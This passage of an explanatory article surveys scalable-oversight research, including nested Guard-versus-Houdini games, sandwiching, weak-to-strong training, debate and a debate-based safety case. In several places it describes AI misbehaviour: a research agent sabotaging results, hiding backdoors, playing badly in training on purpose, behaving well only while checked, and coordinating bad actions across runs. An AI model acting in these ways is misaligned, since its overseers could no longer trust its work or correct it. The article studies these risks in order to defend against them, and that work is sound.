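3. With this help they collect verdicts on the stronger policy and use them to revalidate or retrain the judge.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new generation.

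Then no judge has to work far outside its validated range. The support company's engineers can't trace an interaction between eleven network settings, but a model they have already checked might take them through it two settings at a time. Singh's group restored the accuracy of outdated judges by retraining them with an answer key. The induction is meant to replace that key with verdicts from humans assisted by models.

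Unlike a step in a mathematical induction, each step here succeeds only with some probability. If each generation has a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all have gone right falls below one half at the fourteenth. To be 95% sure that the first ten generations all went right, the company would need a 99.5% chance at each.

Those figures assume that failures are independent, which may be too optimistic. If the engineers approve a model that explains the settings wrongly, it becomes their assistant for the next assessment, and its error can spread to the new labels, the judge and the next policy. Later models may also correct earlier errors, as AI auditors did when they found faults in expert-written answer keys, though people still had to confirm those faults.

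### How the chance of success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this process. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to stop misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Models play both roles against one another, and the results give each model an Elo rating, the kind that ranks chess players, for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

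p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and against a Houdini 400 points ahead it wins 9% of the time.

The group then related these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena score. In the nested version, the first Guard oversees a slightly more able Houdini, which becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the model of interest. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the ability gap between each Guard and its Houdini, but each added step can also fail.

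The table applies their formula to a final model 400 points more able than the first Guard, assuming both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability.

| Number of steps | Overall success if a Guard beats an equally able Houdini 91% of the time | Overall success if it does so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Splitting the gap helps a little when the game favours the Guard and does harm when the game is even. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern more generally: a single step is best whenever the Houdini does at least as well as an equally capable Guard. So the induction can rescue oversight only on tasks where catching misbehaviour is already much easier than getting away with it.

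The group measured the ratings in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, a second plays its monitor and a third narrates. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, as the Guard, picks one. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge would succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin.

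These percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to single games, since nobody played the nested version. The games are also crude. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and people would find many of the backdoors obvious. In Backdoor Code, better models were more likely to write a fault that worked but no better at hiding one, so part of the Houdinis' improvement is ordinary programming skill. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a real judge would fare. It matters more that the balance between Guard and Houdini differed from game to game, because a developer has some choice over how to set up the checking.

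### People with a model to help them

Sandwiching is an experimental design to test whether help from a model makes people better evaluators. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results only at the end. The support company's trainees, grading old complaints, would be in a sandwiching experiment if they could question the model as they worked.

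Bowman's group let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used stored answers in place of experts. One task was 100 specialised exam questions, and the other was 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. People working with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who scored far higher unaided than the others (84% against 57% on one task, 89% against 49% on the other), because that person was not less capable than the model.

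Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) weakened this result in *Confirmation bias*, which reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people did worse when they talked to the assistant for more than one turn. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy beats the person or the assistant working alone, but it doesn't involve catching the assistant's mistakes, and the advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

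Recchia's group then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects the participants knew little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions and then discussed them with an older OpenAI model that was right about three of the four. The discussion raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This half did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

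In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, and ten people who used only a web search scored 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus for correct answers did not prevent this. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information about which answers were right.

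These accuracy figures understate the problem for validation. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but will rate the model as 100% accurate. If the support company used such verdicts as its standard, it would find no errors by the policy, or by a judge that always approved the policy's answers.

Both studies tested only simple kinds of help on two-option questions, so they don't show that better methods would fail. But Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed judges who only heard a modern model argue for its own answer.

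### Labels from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong generalisation asks how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI put a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and measured its performance, called the weak performance.
2. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. The result is the weak-to-strong performance.
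3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on flawed labels reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite the flawed labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) adds that the measure is invalid if the weak model outperforms the ceiling.

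On language benchmarks, large models recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the large model grew. The most relevant result here is for ChatGPT reward models, because a reward model is an AI judge, and on that task large models usually recovered only about 10%. In the example above, a 10% recovery would raise accuracy from 60% to 63%, although the large model could reach 90% with correct labels.

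One remedy is to add a training term that, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues (2024) report that with this term, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. EleutherAI, a research group, compared several methods in its own experiments and saw possible signs of consistent improvement only with methods of this kind. The approach depends on the strong model already knowing the right answer. If the model is confidently wrong, the term would help it ignore a correct supervisor.

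*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested what happens when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it learned from. With 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model performed worse than its supervisor. This matters for the induction because every supervisor has to label the work of a policy newer than those it learned from, so it would face a shift each time.

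Training for too long on the weak labels also does harm. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds in theory that the result depends mainly on the weak model's quality and on keeping the strong model from overfitting its labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reduces overfitting by improving both the labels and the questions. But a developer needs correct labels to calculate the PGR, and without them would struggle to tell when the strong model had begun to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

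### Two models arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person decides which is right, and the winner gets the reward. If one copy claims that two of the eleven network settings conflict, the other must deny or explain it, and they narrow the dispute until an engineer only has to check one line in a manual. The approach assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

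*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that debate could let a judge with modest computing power settle problems whose full solutions might be far too long to read, if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly. Real debaters have limits, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong but can't show the judge where.

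Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved the accuracy of human and AI judges in experiments where the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text the judge can't read, but not reliably where they have little or no such advantage. The second case seems closer to superhuman policies, whose advantage would lie in reasoning as well as in information.

The choice of comparison also matters. Many studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer assigned by the researchers. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only 50% of the time, and almost any method looks good by comparison. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues that used a harder comparison, a consultant that chose its own answer. With weak AI judges, debate had no consistent advantage overall.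 Debate led to better verdicts when the model's own answer was wrong and worse ones when it was right. A developer who mainly wants to avoid approving bad answers might accept that trade.

On three of the four question sets in Engels's experiments, more capable judges decided debates better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. It would be good news if this pattern continued, but Recchia's group points out that the questions never got harder. The more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers, in which case the debates contributed little to their improvement.

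### Experts who can only rule answers out

The methods so far give one evaluator more help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead divides the work between specialists. It covers questions too broad for any single expert to answer, though an expert can still say when the answer lies outside their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

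Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that answer is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" gives what they call a complementary label, an answer known to be wrong. If q is the share of complementary labels that the policy avoids, its accuracy A is estimated by

A = (K − 1) q − (K − 2).

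Suppose the support company has one specialist each for routing, firewalls, hardware and accounts, and its model must say which of the four areas is causing a fault. If the model avoids the area a specialist has ruled out in 90% of cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that guessed at random would avoid that area 75% of the time, so its estimated accuracy would be 25%, which is correct for guessing among four areas.

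This lets the company estimate accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers. It could do so for each version of its model and check whether its AI judge ranks the versions in the same order.

Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the company needs more of them. With K options and accuracy A, it takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) n complementary labels to match the precision of n ordinary ones. That is nearly four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. Yin's group tested the estimator on standard benchmarks, mostly with GPT-5-nano. When they used enough complementary labels to match the precision of the ordinary ones, the estimates were within about 4 percentage points of the accuracy measured with every known answer. On a financial data set with 16 industries, estimates from complementary labels alone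 were very noisy, as expected from the formula. The group also used such labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-made designs.

The researchers produced the labels in these tests from the known answers, not from specialists, so the labels contained no mistakes. Small error rates could matter a great deal, because the formula multiplies the error in q by K − 1. Suppose there are four options and a specialist wrongly rules out the correct answer one time in ten. A model that is right 90% of the time would then appear to be right about 82% of the time, and a better model would lose slightly more. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure, and suggest extending the method to allow for it.

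The method also requires exactly one correct option, belonging to exactly one specialist. A fault caused by an interaction between eleven settings may not belong to any specialist. Each could then truthfully say that the fault isn't in their area, and together they would rule out every option.

### When no single error does much harm

When stakes are low, developers can accept that the judge will sometimes be wrong about a new policy and try to limit the harm. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, a system that behaves badly when conditions change can keep learning from new data and will improve before it does serious damage. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance that a judge will work on the next policy, as long as the checking continues.

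Christiano states the goal as a limit on the total loss compared with a perfectly behaved system. Over T decisions, the loss should be of the order of

ρ k √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the first. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Low stakes give little assurance when outcomes arrive after a long delay k. Suppose the support company treats each day's conversations as one decision. Its average daily loss over T days is then at most about ρk/√T, where ρ is the loss on the worst possible day. This bound doesn't fall below ρ until k² days have passed, which is 49 days if results arrive after a week and 365 years if they arrive after a year. The estimate is a rough worst case that ignores the constant in the formula, and real learning could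 be much faster.

Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the system learns from the true value of each decision. He says nobody can expect to have this, partly because some decisions get no feedback for years, and hopes a weaker guarantee would be enough. Buhl and colleagues note that a judge that is consistently wrong in a share ε of cases adds a second term to the loss, of the order of ρεT. If the company makes 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows 10 times and the second grows 100 times. Retraining therefore limits the harm from a new policy's unfamiliar behaviour but does not correct errors that the judge keeps making. It may make those errors worse, since each round optimises further against the same judge.

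The argument also does not make every low-stakes situation safe. Christiano points out that the world can get worse through many small changes, none of which people understand.

### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case that combines debate with low stakes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs covers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

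The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use debate to train the agent to be honest, and continue this training while it works, with a debate over each action. They also check the finished paper with further debates, and use it only if it passes every one.

The argument rests on four claims, all of which need evidence that nobody has yet.

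| Claim | Support the sketch gives | What it leaves to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Diminishing returns from further training, and theory about simpler games | A guarantee that the agent isn't avoiding good strategies on purpose |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | An argument that debate approximates a full check of every argument and counterargument | Proof that the method defeats obfuscated arguments, evidence that small errors along the way don't change the result, and a limit on the judges' consistent errors |
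| The share of wrong answers stays small in use | Continued training | Evidence that the retraining is frequent enough and works as intended |
| So few wrong answers can't cause a disaster | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that the agent can't learn to do it with fewer, or coordinate between runs |

The last row matters because the limit is on the average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An average run has only two bad actions, but 100 runs have 200, enough to sabotage ten runs if the agent could concentrate them. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

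The second row depends on an AI judge, a model trained to imitate human judges because people can't decide every debate. The developer must show that people's verdicts have no large consistent errors and that the model imitates them faithfully. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with the truth in fields such as mathematics, but admit that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Their method for overseeing a superhuman policy therefore requires knowing when a judge validated on checkable work will be reliable elsewhere.

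The debate sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques, and is presented as a way to identify the missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for alignment more broadly. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while in AI they have mostly been written after development to justify the system. The debate sketch is a partial exception, since it shapes how developers would train the agent and requires them to keep training it during deployment.

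### Objections to the whole approach

The oldest worry is that an evaluator may reward whatever looks true to it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrated this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A system that people have trained to answer their questions may have learned to report what it knows, or to say what a person watching the screen would believe. The report called the second kind of model a human simulator. Both kinds give the same answer whenever the person is right, so correctly labelled examples don't distinguish them, and wrongly labelled ones favour the simulator.

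An AI judge can have the same fault. A judge that recognises good network advice and a judge that predicts the engineers' opinion of it would score the same in validation on every problem the engineers understand. Weak-to-strong experiments offer some hope, since strong models often did better than the supervisors whose labels they learned from, but the gain was smallest when the task was to train a reward model. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate only has to deal with consistent errors, because random ones average out in training, and suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are predictably biased. A criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as customers' return rates or formal proof, avoids the problem altogether, but few tasks have one.

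A policy may also behave well only while someone is checking it. Buhl's group proposes checking everything, so that the agent faces the same incentives in use as in training. The agent could still have played badly on purpose in training, to prevent training from reinforcing strategies it wanted to hide. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing as well as it could. The group says it doesn't know how to get a reliable guarantee. Checking actions afterwards also can't undo a catastrophe, so this approach works only where the stakes are low. For higher stakes, the group suggests checking proposed actions before the agent takes them.

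Finally, all these experiments relied on correct answers that would be missing in a real superhuman case. Bowman's participants had their answers checked against an answer key, the PGR requires a model trained on correct labels, and Yin's researchers made their labels from known answers. Bowman and colleagues reply that the answers only serve to test the technique. If a technique keeps succeeding on the first attempt, across many tasks and increasingly capable models, people would have grounds to use it without an answer key.

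This reply replaces an assumption about the judge with one about the technique. A company that has seen a technique work on twenty tasks with known answers must still assume that a twenty-first task, whose answer is unknown, is like the others. Schultzberg must make the same assumption about changes to a product. One advantage of making the assumption about the technique is that tasks with known answers are plentiful. Another is that researchers can deliberately widen the gap between evaluator and model and measure how the success rate changes. In Engels and colleagues' four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap grew.
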